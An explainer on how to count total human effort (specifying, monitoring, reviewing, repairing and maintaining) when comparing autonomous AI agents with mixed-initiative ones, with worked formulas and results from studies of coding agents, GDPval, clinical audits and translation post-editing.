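# Measuring total human effort when comparing autonomous and mixed-initiative AI systems

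## What is being compared, and why count the human's work?

An AI system can carry out a task alone or with a person, exchanging questions, suggestions and corrections as they work. Employers, developers and researchers compare the two arrangements to decide which suits a given job. Both need human work, because someone has to say what the system should do and someone usually has to check whether the result is usable. Total human effort is the sum of all the human work on the task, regardless of who does it or when. A comparison that omits part of this work can favour a system merely because its users do their work at a stage that isn't measured.

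Suppose a billing program rounds some invoices to the wrong cent. A programmer can fix it alone by reproducing the error, finding the faulty line, changing it and running the tests. Or the programmer can describe the error to an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, through software tools) and turn to other work. Forty minutes later, the agent returns a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others review before accepting. The programmer reads it, finds that it also changes how refunds are rounded, and has to undo that part. Alternatively, the agent stops after five minutes to ask whether refunds follow the same rule. The programmer interrupts other work to answer in one sentence, and later receives a shorter change that is quicker to check.

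The program ends up correct every time, so the success rate is the same for each way of working. The effort each one took depends on how long the programmer spent describing, reading and undoing, and on how badly the question disrupted their other work.

### Autonomous and mixed-initiative systems

An autonomous AI system receives a task and returns a result without human help in between. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides such delegated work into three steps: stating what to do, doing it, and checking the result against the request. Stating the task is human work, and checking the result often is too, so "autonomous" describes only the second step. In a mixed-initiative system, the person and the AI can each act, ask, interrupt or take over during the task.

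These are the ends of a range, and people use the same product at many points along it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier attributed the decisions in each session to either the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). The agent took about eight actions per instruction when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. These shares don't measure effort, since one planning decision may take an hour of thought. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, a substantial part of all activity, so the figures don't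 cover fully autonomous use.

The term "mixed-initiative" is much older than these products. It appears in the title of Carbonell's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis on computer teaching, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. Researchers who studied conversation then used it to describe how control passes from one speaker to the other. In *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, Walker and Whittaker (1990) traced these shifts with rules based on the type of each utterance. *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997) distinguished leading the conversation from leading the task, because a speaker can take over one without the other. The same distinction applies to current agents. When an agent asks the programmer about refunds, it briefly leads the conversation, but the programmer still decides how refunds should work.

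Interface researchers came to mixed initiative in the 1990s through a disagreement over whether to build software agents that would sense what a user was doing and act on the user's behalf, or better tools for direct manipulation, which let users do things themselves with menus, buttons and windows. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), offered mixed initiative as a way past this disagreement. She described it as a flexible strategy in which human and computer each contribute what they do best, at the most suitable time. James Allen's definition, which Jiang and Arkin (2015) quote, adds that in the most general case the parties negotiate their roles as they solve the problem, rather than having them fixed in advance.

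### When should a system act, ask or stay silent?

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a rule for deciding when a mixed-initiative system should act. The running example in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is LookOut, a program that read the e-mail a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with a draft appointment. Under Horvitz's rule, the system should take the option with the greatest expected value for the user, counting both the benefit of help and the burden of unwanted help or needless questions.

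Write *p* for the probability that the user wants the service, and give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Then:

- expected utility of acting = *p* · u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(act, unwanted)
- expected utility of doing nothing = *p* · u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(nothing, unwanted)

Let *B* be what the user gains from wanted help, compared with no help, and *L* what the user loses from unwanted help. The system should act when the probability that the user wants help is above the threshold *p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*). If *L* is three times *B*, the system needs to be more than 75% sure that the user wants help.

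Asking adds another line to the calculation. A question to a user who wants no help usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and a question to a user who does want help is usually worth less than the help itself. Two thresholds follow, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting. Some invented utilities show how they behave:

| Option | User wants the service | User does not want it |
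|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, the system should stay silent when *p* is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78. If the user is busy and any question lowers utility by a further 0.2, asking is no longer better than both alternatives at any probability, even though the question's wording and chance of being useful are unchanged. All three options are equally good at *p* = 0.56, and either silence or action is better than asking at every other probability. Horvitz also lets the other utilities vary with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, while a user in a hurry loses more from missing help, which lowers it.

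Current research applies the same reasoning to agents that run on language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires of the user. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the option of correcting the agent after it acts, which the 1999 calculation lacks. Their agent compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result. When corrections take little effort, it often calculates that asking adds nothing.

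Each of these calculations needs a figure for the burden of demanding a person's attention. LookOut came with default utilities that users could change. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user adjust the figure, and in their experiments a language model played the user. Neither design measures how much a question burdens a person at work.

### Time, quality and the three arms of a comparison

Active human time is the time a person spends working on the task. Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of the task until its result is accepted, including waiting. In the billing example, the agent's forty-minute run counts toward elapsed time but not active time, provided that the programmer is actually doing something else during the run.

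That proviso is often doubtful. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports times for CowPilot, a web-browsing agent that works alongside its user. On standard tasks, the agent ran for 93.1 seconds on average and the human interventions took 23.9 seconds. Users reported preferring a later version that did not need continuous monitoring, which suggests that many had been watching the earlier one. Anyone who watched throughout spent about two minutes on a task, rather than the 23.9 seconds counted as intervention. Participants gave a neutral 4.05 on average when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent.

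Waiting can also change what people do. In the bargaining game of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), AI advice took 10.55 seconds on average to arrive in a 60-second turn. The delay put players under pressure, and many made a quick move of their own instead of following the advice. A slow assistant can thus lower the quality of the joint result even if waiting takes no effort.

The comparison has to include quality as well as time, because a system can always save time by delivering something worse. One remedy is to hold quality fixed and measure how much effort each system needs to reach the same standard. Elapsed time therefore runs until the result is *accepted*, not until the agent first delivers one.

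A full comparison has three arms, or conditions: a person working without AI, the AI working without help after its instructions, and the two working together. The human-only arm measures the counterfactual time, which is how long the same task would have taken without AI. The other two arms measure AI-only performance and joint performance, but joint performance means little unless the human effort is reported with it. All three arms are needed to look for complementarity, where the person and AI together do better than either does alone.

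*Choose Your Agent* has this structure. Its AI agents, playing without people, achieved a scaled surplus (a measure of the gains from bargaining) of 0.595, compared with 0.537 for people without AI. The study then gave people the same underlying agent as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. Some of the gap between the two scores may reflect differences in setting, because the agents' score came from simulation and the human score from an earlier study.

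Researchers usually guard against that problem with a randomized trial, which assigns people or tasks to arms by chance so that the arms differ systematically only in the treatment. Every estimate from such a trial has a margin of error, which researchers express as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, commonly 95%.

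### What a success rate leaves out

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how a success rate can put two systems in the wrong order. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, for example whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. A simple rule accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

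*R* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *h*,

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the success rate among those answers, and *h* the success rate of the reviewers.

To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%, although their accuracy working alone was nearly equal (72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5). Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply, so the review rule selected more of the cases that needed checking. The published reliabilities (0.856 for Sonnet 5 and 0.828 for GPT-5.4) imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

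The success rate of human and AI together can be just as misleading. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest reliability in the study, 0.900, but it reached the target only by sending every case to a reviewer. At the other extreme, GLM-5.2 needed review of 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 0.762. The lower end of its confidence interval was 0.725, below the target, so Chatrath and colleagues did not count it as passing.

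Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers get 90% of cases right. They also counted reviewed cases rather than minutes, and a doubtful audit may well take longer to review than an easy one. The amount of review at a single target is also an unreliable basis for comparison. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review against MiniMax's 33.9% because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by a wide margin. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. Despite these limitations, it still follows from the formula that a system's accuracy alone does not determine how many of its answers people must check.

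### Why fewer interventions need not mean less work

An intervention is one occasion on which a person answers, redirects, edits or takes over from the AI during a task. Interventions are easy to count, but fewer of them doesn't always mean less human work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with around ten Claude Code sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Beginners seldom had to interrupt because they were vetting each step beforehand. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, and beginners mostly kept those settings. Only about 20% of their sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. Which group spent more minutes per task is unknown, since Anthropic measured how often people stepped in and not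 how long it took them.

Not every interruption is a sign of trouble. In 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The agent had saved them work, but the interruption adds as much to the count as a rescue does. Answering the agent's questions also takes human work, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

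Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence that the tool improved, but it would be stronger evidence that people did less work if Anthropic had also recorded how long they spent checking and repairing the results afterwards. A run without interruptions can take more human work in total. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) points out that an ambiguous request can set off a long series of actions, some of them irreversible, before the user can notice the misunderstanding. The agent that altered the refunds ran for forty minutes without intervention, and the programmer did the extra work after it had finished.

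## Which human work belongs in the total?

The programmer who gives the invoice error to an agent works on it at several different times, so timing only the periods when the agent's window is open will miss some of that work. Xu and colleagues divide human effort into specification, supervision, correction and integration into later work, and treat computation as a further resource. Each category covers work that people do at different times and for different reasons, so a finer list is easier to measure.

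Many of the examples below come from *The Work Behind Delegation* by Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026). They watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then asked each one to draw a diagram of how they supervise the agents.

### From the first instruction to upkeep

Specifying the task means saying what is wrong and what would count as right. One developer writes down the situation, the criteria for success and what to watch out for. Others revise the plan with the AI several times before letting it start. Describing a small task can take longer than doing it. *Position* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a half-hour team meeting next week on any day but Thursday. This takes seconds in a calendar program but often needs a back-and-forth exchange with an agent.

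Supplying context means giving the agent the information it needs besides the request. In the billing example, that information might be the company's refund rule, which exists only in an old e-mail that the programmer has to find. Benchmarks usually provide such material. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) put the full context in the prompt. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. The benchmark does not measure the time someone spent writing the other 58%.

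Waiting belongs in the total only when the person can't use the time. One of the developers plans the next task while an agent runs, and another does other work or watches YouTube. A forty-minute wait is long enough for any of these. A ninety-second wait is usually too short to start anything else, so a task with twenty of them can waste half an hour of the person's time.

Monitoring means reading the agent's reasoning, the commands it executes and the files it changes during a run. People do this intermittently. One developer said of the agent's messages, "Sometimes I read them and sometimes I don't." A study should therefore count each minute of a run as either monitoring or waiting, not both.

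Answering a question includes reading it, finding the answer and resuming the interrupted work. The programmer may need ten seconds to type the one sentence about refunds and several minutes to return to what they were doing. When several agents are running, their questions also compete for the same person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation, in which each question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer by searching.

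Reviewing covers reading the finished changes, running tests and trying out the result. Part of it is specification done late. A developer in the study by Park and colleagues explained that a plan can't hold everything one intends, that the agent guesses at what is missing, and that the guesses become visible only at review. This is how the programmer finds out that the agent has changed how refunds are rounded.

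When the review turns up a fault, the person can instruct the agent again, repair the result by hand, or discard it and start over. This correction work may also fall on someone else. *The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025), a programmer's essay on whether AI tools pay for themselves, describes a junior developer who builds on an AI's answer without noticing that it is wrong. A senior colleague later has to untangle the misunderstanding, and from then on every minute that passes uses two minutes of human time, one from each developer.

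Integration starts once someone has accepted the result. The programmer merges the change with what colleagues have written in the meantime and tells the support team that some invoices will now differ by a cent. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent drafts a recurring business report, but other teams must confirm the inputs and approve changes before anyone can use the report.

Developers regularly maintain standing instructions for their agents, tests and connections to data. This upkeep serves many tasks, so each task's total should include a share of it. The share depends on the number of tasks. In an invented case from *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), an automated review system needs 66 hours of human support a month. That is about 0.7 hours per review if there are 95 reviews a month, but 13.2 hours if there are five, which brings the total human time per review above the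 24 hours it took before automation.

### What published formulas leave out

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a single ratio for judging delegated work:

leverage = human work displaced / (planning time + time spent on interrupts + review time).

The ratio is based on the idea that every task needs a certain amount of information from a person, who can choose only when to provide it. A programmer who doesn't mention refunds at the start will have to answer a question about them later or discover the problem at review. Loosmore expects late information to take more time in general, because it causes rework and switches of attention, but leaves measuring the extra time to future studies. *Leverage Laws* is a proposal and contains no measurements. It also assumes that the task succeeds, and Loosmore lists failure among the open problems. This gap is serious because an agent can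 have all the information it needs and still make a mistake that planning would not have prevented.

Liu and colleagues count the time a person spends on prompting, clarifying, refining and verifying. Glyph adds up writing the prompt, waiting, checking and the fee. Patwardhan and colleagues count the model's running time, the review and the redoing of failed work. None of the three has a term for integration or a separate term for monitoring, and neither does Loosmore. Only Loosmore includes upkeep, as an extra term for recurring tasks. For waiting, Glyph and Patwardhan's group count the model's whole run, as if the person could do nothing else during it, whereas Loosmore and Liu's group count none of it.

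The upkeep of instructions and similar assets, at least, is too common to ignore. Park and colleagues also collected 1,114 remarks about supervising agents from 30 developer discussions on Reddit. Review was the most common topic, with 366 remarks, but 230 concerned upkeep, more than the 204 about planning. The researchers counted remarks rather than time spent, and they had picked discussions rich in talk of supervision, so the counts only show that developers regard upkeep as a regular part of the job.

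### The total as a formula

For comparing two ways of doing one task, a short formula is often enough:

total = specification + monitoring + review + (probability of failure × repair time).

Specification here includes supplying context, and monitoring includes answering questions and any waiting time the person can't use for something else. Integration and upkeep can be left out of the comparison if they take the same effort under both approaches. Otherwise, they need separate terms in the total.

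In this example with invented numbers, a person can do a task by hand in 120 minutes. On the autonomous route, the person specifies the task, leaves the agent alone and reviews the result. They have to redo 30% of results by hand. On the mixed route, the person also checks in during the run, which shortens the review and cuts the share to redo to 8%.

| Minutes per task | Autonomous | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
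| Specification | 10 | 10 |
| Check-ins | 0 | 18 |
| Review | 15 | 10 |
| Redoing failures | 0.30 × 120 = 36 | 0.08 × 120 = 9.6 |
| Total | 61 | 47.6 |

Both routes are better than working by hand, and the mixed one is better than the autonomous one by 13.4 minutes. Loosmore's ratio, which has no term for failure, would reverse the order of the two routes, giving 120/25 = 4.8 for the autonomous route and 120/38 = 3.2 for the mixed one.

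The result depends on how often the autonomous agent fails. Its total is 25 + 120*f* minutes, where *f* is its failure rate, and this drops below 47.6 minutes once *f* is less than about 19%. A more reliable agent could therefore reverse the ranking without any change in how people work with it. The ranking would also reverse, even at a failure rate of 30%, if the person could repair a bad result instead of starting again and the average repair took less than about 59 minutes.

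### Errors that review misses

The formula so far assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. In practice, the reviewer misses some errors, so the total should also include the probability of a missed error multiplied by the time it takes someone to fix it later.

Suppose review misses an error in 2% of results on the autonomous route and 6% on the mixed route, where the person spends five minutes less on review. If each missed error later takes 600 minutes of someone's time, the totals become 61 + 12 = 73 minutes for the autonomous route and 47.6 + 36 = 83.6 minutes for the mixed route, so the autonomous route now takes less human time. If the miss rates were swapped, counting missed errors would instead increase the mixed route's lead.

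Teams often don't know how much time a missed error will take up. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) suggests reporting the break-even defect cost, which is the time per missed error at which the better choice changes. It equals the minutes saved per task divided by the increase in the rate of missed errors, here 13.4 / 0.04 = 335 minutes. The mixed route is therefore the better choice for a team whose missed errors take an hour to fix, but not for one whose errors lead to weeks of refunds. People working by hand also make mistakes, so a comparison with unaided work should count against the AI only the errors beyond those people would make anyway.

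Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The second group saved 11.5 minutes but was wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so the AI was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

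More review would catch more errors, but each extra minute tends to catch fewer. Both Lijo and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assume this in their models. How long people review also depends on how much they trust the AI. Lijo tested this by having an AI model review drafts with figures from company filings. Wrong figures appeared in 30% of the drafts. When told the true rate, the reviewer checked every time and no errors got through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final texts had a wrong figure. The experiment is small and is not direct evidence about people, but it illustrates why a short review time on its own is poor evidence of low effort, since the reviewer may only have left the work to somebody else.

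### When is it worth trying the AI first?

A common way of working is to let the AI try, check the result, and do the task by hand if the result is bad. Let *H* be the time by hand, *v* the review time and *w* the share of results that pass. The expected time is *v* + (1 − *w*)*H*, since the review always takes place and the manual work only after a failure. This is less than *H* exactly when

*w* > *v* / *H*.

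Trying the AI saves time only if its success rate is higher than the ratio of review time to the time the task takes by hand. If reviewing the output takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the AI has to succeed more than a quarter of the time. Where they matter, time spent specifying the task and waiting time that can't be used for other work are added to the review time in this ratio.

Glyph arrived at the same threshold for a person who keeps prompting until the result is right. In Glyph's example, which is deliberately generous to the AI, a task takes 45 minutes without AI, and each attempt with it takes five minutes to write a prompt, one to wait and five to check. The threshold is then 11/45, or about 24%. The AI barely saves time if one attempt in four succeeds, and it loses time if only one in five does.

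Patwardhan and colleagues made this calculation for 220 of the tasks in GDPval. Professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, by their own estimates, which other experts checked. Reviewing an AI's result took 109 minutes, the time expert graders spent on a task when they first graded it. A result passed if the grader rated it better than the human professional's. If it failed, the calculation adds the full time a professional needs to do the task by hand.

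| Model | Pass rate | Speed-up, AI running time only | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The threshold is 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o falls below it, so using it loses time, while o4-mini is just above it and saves time. Repeated tries increase both the loss and the gain. GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage shrinks to 12% once a person has to review the result and redo the failures. At $361 for a task done by hand and $86 for a review, using GPT-5 was 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

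The calculation is pessimistic about these 2025 models because it assumes that people redo every task the model lost. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing results, they rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. If people redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2. Lijo varies the work needed after a failure from none to a complete redo and gets speed-ups from 1.12 to 3.56. Even a perfect and instant model could not exceed a speed-up of 404/109, or about 3.7, if a person spends 109 minutes reviewing every result.

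Other omissions favour the AI. The calculation leaves out the time spent writing the detailed prompts and assumes that reviewers catch every error. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it also ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which experts found in roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures. But it also omits the review that a human professional's work would normally get, which makes the unaided route look quicker than it is.

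### The cases left to people

In the formula above every case takes the same time by hand. Real cases differ, and the ones an AI passes on to people are often the long ones. Canale deals with this in a study of corporate review procedures, such as the security and legal checks a company runs before it buys software. The accounting covers all human hours in a period:

hours = *n* × [*q* × *h*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *h*₂ + *r*] + *B*.

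Here *n* is the number of cases, *q* the share of cases that go to people, *h*₁ the human time on each of those cases, *h*₂ the human time on each remaining case (such as signatures and spot checks), *r* the average rework per case, and *B* the upkeep. The formula is true by definition and is not a finding about AI.

The share of cases an AI handles can overstate the share of human work it saves, because the cases left to people may take longer than average. Suppose 100 cases take people an average of one hour each, and an AI then handles 80 of them. If the other 20 averaged two hours each before, they account for 40 of the original 100 hours, so automating 80% of cases saves at most 60% of the work. If those 20 now average three hours each, perhaps because someone must first work out what the AI has already done, they take 60 hours. The saving is then at most 40%, before counting checks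 on the 80 automated cases, rework or upkeep.

In Canale's example, an invented organisation has the equivalent of 140 full-time reviewers. After introducing AI, with the same cases going to people, it would need between 44 and 169, depending on how long the difficult cases take and how much checking, rework and support the system requires. The share of cases an AI completes is therefore not enough to tell whether human work falls or rises. Canale's rule is that hours still count when they move to another department or a supplier, which matters wherever one team delegates and another reviews.

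The failure rate also depends on the unit of work. In Canale's own benchmark of 300 synthetic projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 95% of individual reviews but got every review right on only 77% of projects. If one bad review means a person must go through the whole project again, the failure rate to put in the formula is 23%, not 5%. The benchmark didn't measure human hours, so it can't show whether such a system would save any.

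### Can minutes from different people be added?

A sum of minutes counts an hour of a trainee's time the same as an hour of a surgeon's. This is harmless when one person does all the work, as in the table of the two routes, but it can mislead when an AI moves work from one kind of person to another.

Suppose a junior analyst on $30 an hour does a task in 120 minutes. With AI, the analyst spends 10 minutes specifying the task and a senior colleague on $120 an hour spends 40 minutes reviewing the result. Human time falls from 120 minutes to 50, while the wage cost rises from $60 to $85. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, the time people spend on the task and what the employer pays for that time.

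Wages are the obvious but imperfect weights for people's time. If senior reviewers are the bottleneck, an extra 40 minutes of their time delays other projects and costs more than their pay. If the analyst would otherwise be idle, the minutes saved are worth less than the analyst's pay. Customers aren't paid to report a wrong invoice, so a wage-weighted total would count their effort as zero. In the dollar figures for GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues price reviewers' time at the median wage of the occupation whose work they check, which fits review by a peer better than review by a superior.

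The same person's minutes aren't all equivalent either. The mixed route's 18 minutes of check-ins might be one conversation or nine two-minute interruptions. Loosmore therefore gives each interruption its own factor for lost time, but the factor is a guess until someone measures that time.

Combining every measure into a single ratio can hide important differences between agents. Liu and colleagues define the return on using an agent as the gain in quality times the time saved, divided by the monetary cost. An agent that exactly matches the human standard in a tenth of the time has no gain in quality, so its return is zero, the same as for an agent that saves no time.

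Reporting separate figures avoids this problem. Chatrath and colleagues report reliability, human oversight and operating cost side by side for each system, and Lijo keeps minutes and dollars in different columns because the exchange rate between them depends on who is comparing them. If one route is better in every column, no weights are needed. If not, the break-even method works here too. In the analyst's case, the AI saves 110 junior minutes and uses 40 senior ones, so it is worthwhile if a senior minute is worth less than 2.75 junior minutes. It is therefore not worthwhile at these wages, which make a senior minute worth four junior ones.

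## How are human time and attention recorded?

Different ways of recording human time can give very different totals for the same work. Suppose the programmer with the invoice error takes two minutes to type the request, glances at the agent's progress a few times, reads the finished change for fifteen minutes without touching the keyboard, and then deletes three lines. The chat log contains one message, and the editor log contains three deletions. A screen recording shows the change on display for fifteen minutes, but not whether the programmer was reading it. If the programmer fills in a time sheet on Friday, the whole episode may be entered as "invoices, 1 hour".

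| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time sheet | Work of every kind, including calls and meetings | Short tasks and interruptions that people forget or round off |
| Labelled screen recording | What is on the screen from moment to moment | Thinking, looking away, work away from the screen |
| Chat log | Requests, answers and corrections, with their times | Silent reading and checks made outside the chat |
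| Editor log | Keystrokes, edits and the pauses between them | The reason for a pause |
| Count of interventions | How often the person stepped in | How long each one took, and the watching in between |
| Edit distance | How far the accepted result differs from the AI's draft | Reading, searching and abandoned attempts |
| Workload questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | How long it took |

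### Recordings, logs and questionnaires

Screen recordings give the fullest record of work at a computer, but someone has to label them. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to add features to an unfamiliar web application. Sessions lasted up to two hours and 15 minutes. The researchers assigned every moment to exactly one of fourteen activities, such as writing a prompt, watching the agent work, reviewing its output, testing, or being idle, so that no time was counted twice.

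The developers spent an average of about 19% of their sessions watching the agent work, or roughly 26 minutes of a full-length session. A study that timed only prompt writing would have missed this time. Four developers who passed few tests and explained their solutions poorly averaged 11.3%, while one of the more successful developers reached 39.6%. But developers who watched more did not always achieve more. One watched for 38.0% of the session and passed only 31 of the 136 tests. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, and Qiao and colleagues warn that having a window open doesn't prove that a developer was paying attention to it. Their monitoring figures may therefore be too high, and their figures for reading code too low.

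In the same study, one developer passed 112 tests but could not explain the solution. This developer asked the agent to check its work in 29.5% of prompts and rarely reviewed the output personally. Someone who read only the prompts in the chat log could easily mistake these requests for careful human checking.

However, chat logs are plentiful and easy to collect, and researchers can test some of what they infer from them. When Anthropic used a model to classify Claude Code sessions, it compared the labels with automatic records of changes to the code. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained such changes. This supports the classification of what people were doing, but doesn't verify how long they spent doing it.

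Questionnaires can detect differences in workload between tasks that take equally long. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. These ratings cannot be converted into minutes. People also use rating scales differently, so it is safer to compare one person's ratings across systems than to compare different people's ratings. Questions about time saved are even harder to answer, because people have to imagine how long the work would otherwise have taken. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, acknowledges this difficulty but still plans to use questionnaires, with carefully chosen questions, alongside other data.

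### Time, edits and mental effort

Researchers have measured correction work longest in machine translation, where translators "post-edit" a machine's draft. Studies of post-editing commonly use Krings's 2001 distinction between three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time spent. Technical effort is the typing, deleting and moving of text. Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding the errors and deciding how to correct them. Temporal effort includes the time spent on the other two, and Krings considered cognitive effort decisive.

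Edits are the easiest to count. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined the translation edit rate as

TER = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations.

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words elsewhere. Each counts as one edit, however far the words move. In an example from the paper, a machine's sentence needs one move, two replacements and one insertion to match a 13-word reference translation, so its TER is 4/13, or 31%. The sentence was already fluent and lacked only the word "American", and the other three edits only replaced one acceptable wording with another.

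Human-targeted TER, or HTER, avoids most of these false errors. A person corrects the machine's draft until it is fluent and has the right meaning, staying as close to the draft as possible, and HTER counts the edits between the draft and the corrected version. For two systems' translations of 100 Arabic sentences, the edit rate fell from 49.6% with ordinary references to 33.5% with the corrected versions as references.

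HTER measures the distance between two texts, so it doesn't capture the work of turning one into the other. Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to keep the number of edits down, and the annotators needed three to seven minutes per sentence. A low HTER can therefore result from long thought. Similarly, the programmer deleted three lines but needed fifteen minutes of reading to find out that they had to be removed.

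Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, examined sentences where perceived effort did not match the amount of editing. Three professional translators had rated how much correction machine translations from English into Spanish needed. In 37 cases, they judged that at least half the sentence needed editing, but the actual edit rate was no more than a third. These sentences averaged 40 words, compared with 19 for sentences that had similar edit rates but seemed easy. More of their words also changed position (24% against 15%). Where translators had underestimated the editing, more of the edits changed only a word's form, such as its ending. The ratings are indirect evidence of mental effort because they estimate the editing needed. Still, they suggest that length and word order make a text harder to correct than the number of edits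 implies.

Keystroke counts, like edit counts, leave out the time people spend reading a draft. Participants in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) pressed 1.33 keys per character of the source text when they translated from scratch and 0.54 when they post-edited, a reduction of 59%. An earlier study of a literary text had found a reduction of only 23%. Neither figure shows how much time people saved.

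*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) separately records "think time", the time between a translator entering a sentence and making the first edit. More than 30 professional translators took part. Better translation systems led to fewer changes but not reliably to faster work. Across all the machine systems, one extra point on BLEU, an automatic score of translation quality, was associated with an increase of 0.044 seconds per word.

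Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, examined commercial data covering 90 million words by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs. Post-editing was usually but not always faster than translating from scratch. Speeds varied so much that averages could be misleading, and Terribile warns against using edit distance as a proxy.

*Assessing MT with measures of PE effort* notes that other research has found only weak correlations between the three kinds of effort. Koponen, Aziz and colleagues therefore suggest, in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, using time to capture some of the mental work that HTER leaves out. For the same reason, minutes are a better basis than edits for a total of human effort. Edits can help explain how people spent that time.

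### Predicting correction time from the edits

Timing every correction is expensive, so it would be useful to estimate the time from the edits alone. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested this on tools that correct English grammar. They took 5,789 sentences from two standard test sets and ran each through two correction tools. Eight professional editors then corrected the originals and the tools' outputs, 17,367 versions in all, with as few changes as possible, while survey software timed them. A different editor handled each version of a sentence, so no editor worked faster from having seen the sentence before.

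The tools saved the editors about 4 seconds per sentence, out of roughly 31. Vadehra and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the correction time from the number and type of edits and the sentence's length. The best models' predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, so they accounted for about a third of the variation (0.565² ≈ 0.32). They were off by 16 to 19 seconds on average, more than half the time a typical correction took. Such models are too imprecise to estimate the time for a single sentence, but their errors may partly cancel out over thousands of sentences.

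Rewording and punctuation changes added the most to the predicted time. Deciding whether a sentence needed correction also had a large effect. If the sentence is already correct, that decision produces no edits, so the effort measured by HTER would be zero.

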